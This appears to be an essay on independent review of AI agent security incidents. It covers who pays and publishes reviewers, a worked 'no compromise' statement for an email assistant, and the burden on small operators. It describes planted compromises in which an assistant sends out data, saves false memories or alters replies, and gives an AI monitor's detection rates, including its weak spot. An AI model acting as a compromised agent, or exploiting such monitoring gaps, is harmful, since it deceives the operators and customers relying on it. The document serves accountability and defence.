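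Reviewers' right to publish has also varied. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers have more reason to believe a reviewer's favourable findings if it can also publish criticism.

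After an ordinary breach, the company usually hires an incident-response firm. The firm's investigators are experienced, but the company pays the firm, chooses what they investigate and usually decides what customers get to read.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may choose their auditors before they know those standards.

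| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | METR took no payment from OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR, after OpenAI removed non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Not stated with the terms |
| Incident-response firm | The company | The company | Usually the company |
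| Auditors promised to the White House | Probably each company | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

Unpaid reviewers have less reason to please the company, but they can take on only a few cases, so the company will probably have to pay for most reviews. It could still set a fixed fee and pay it in advance, let its customers choose the reviewer, and let the reviewer widen the scope if records are missing. It could also agree to remove text only to protect personal data and security secrets, and the reviewer could state whether anything important was removed, as METR did in its OpenAI report. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

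### A bounded claim, written out

Yue Zhao and colleagues argue that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. When the claim is that no exploitation occurred, a definition of compromise replaces the policy. The furniture maker's statement might read as follows, with invented details.

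> We found no compromise of our email assistant between 1 March and 30 June 2026, when it had a flaw that its provider has since fixed. By a compromise we mean a run in which someone without authority over the assistant made it act for them. We chose this definition, the records and the search method before we began. The provider's billing records show 41,200 runs in this period. We have transcripts of 40,376, or 98%. The other 824 took place between 9 and 11 May, when our logging failed, and we don't know what happened in them. A gateway that the assistant cannot change recorded the transcripts. Our accountant has received the log's root every evening since January, and the log still matches those roots. Our mail company lists 38,950 messages from the assistant's account. The transcripts include all of these except 779 sent between 9 and 11 May. Every sent message in the transcripts is also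 on the mail company's list. An AI reviewer read every transcript, looking for actions that the employee's request did not call for. Our staff checked its 310 alerts and found no compromise. An outside security firm tested this search by planting 200 compromised runs. We found 180, including all 160 in which the assistant sent out data or saved a false memory, but only 20 of the 40 in which it changed a detail in a reply. We could easily have missed a real attack of that kind. We did not search employees' personal AI accounts or the provider's own systems. Two of our customers chose the security firm, and we paid it. It may publish its findings without our approval, after removing personal data. If anyone shows us a compromised run from this period, we will withdraw this statement publicly.

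Customers can adapt these figures to their own concerns. Someone who considers all the tested techniques equally likely can put the search's chance of finding a compromise at 0.98 × 0.90, or 88%. A search that found nothing would then lower an initial suspicion of 10% to about 1.3%. A customer worried only about altered delivery dates would use 0.98 × 0.50, or 49%, and the same result would lower the 10% to about 5.4%.

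### The case against asking this of small operators

A small company may be unable to produce such a statement, because someone has to build realistic attacks, check hundreds of alerts and reconcile the records, which could take weeks of specialist work. A provider can spread that cost over thousands of customers, but a furniture maker with a few dozen employees would have to bear it alone. The AI reading is affordable, at about $1,200 for 40,376 transcripts, using the text size and price assumed earlier for a full log. But the company may use a hosted product that doesn't give it full transcripts.

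A strict requirement could also discourage candour. A company that admits it missed half of one kind of planted attack looks worse than a competitor that says only "no evidence of exploitation". Small companies might say nothing, or copy the model statement without doing the work it describes. Customers would then get precise figures backed by no more evidence than the old phrase was.

Providers could do most of this work instead of operators. A provider could plant attacks in its own product, publish the sensitivity of its detector, send each customer a daily root, and supply a count of runs to compare with the transcripts. The operator would then have to report only its settings, gaps and the results of its search. An agent that can reach patient files or make payments deserves closer checks even in a small company, because the harm depends on what the agent can do.

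If even that is too much, an operator can still state the limits of what it knows with almost no effort. It could say, for example, "The flaw was open for four months. We keep transcripts for 30 days, so we can't tell what happened before June."
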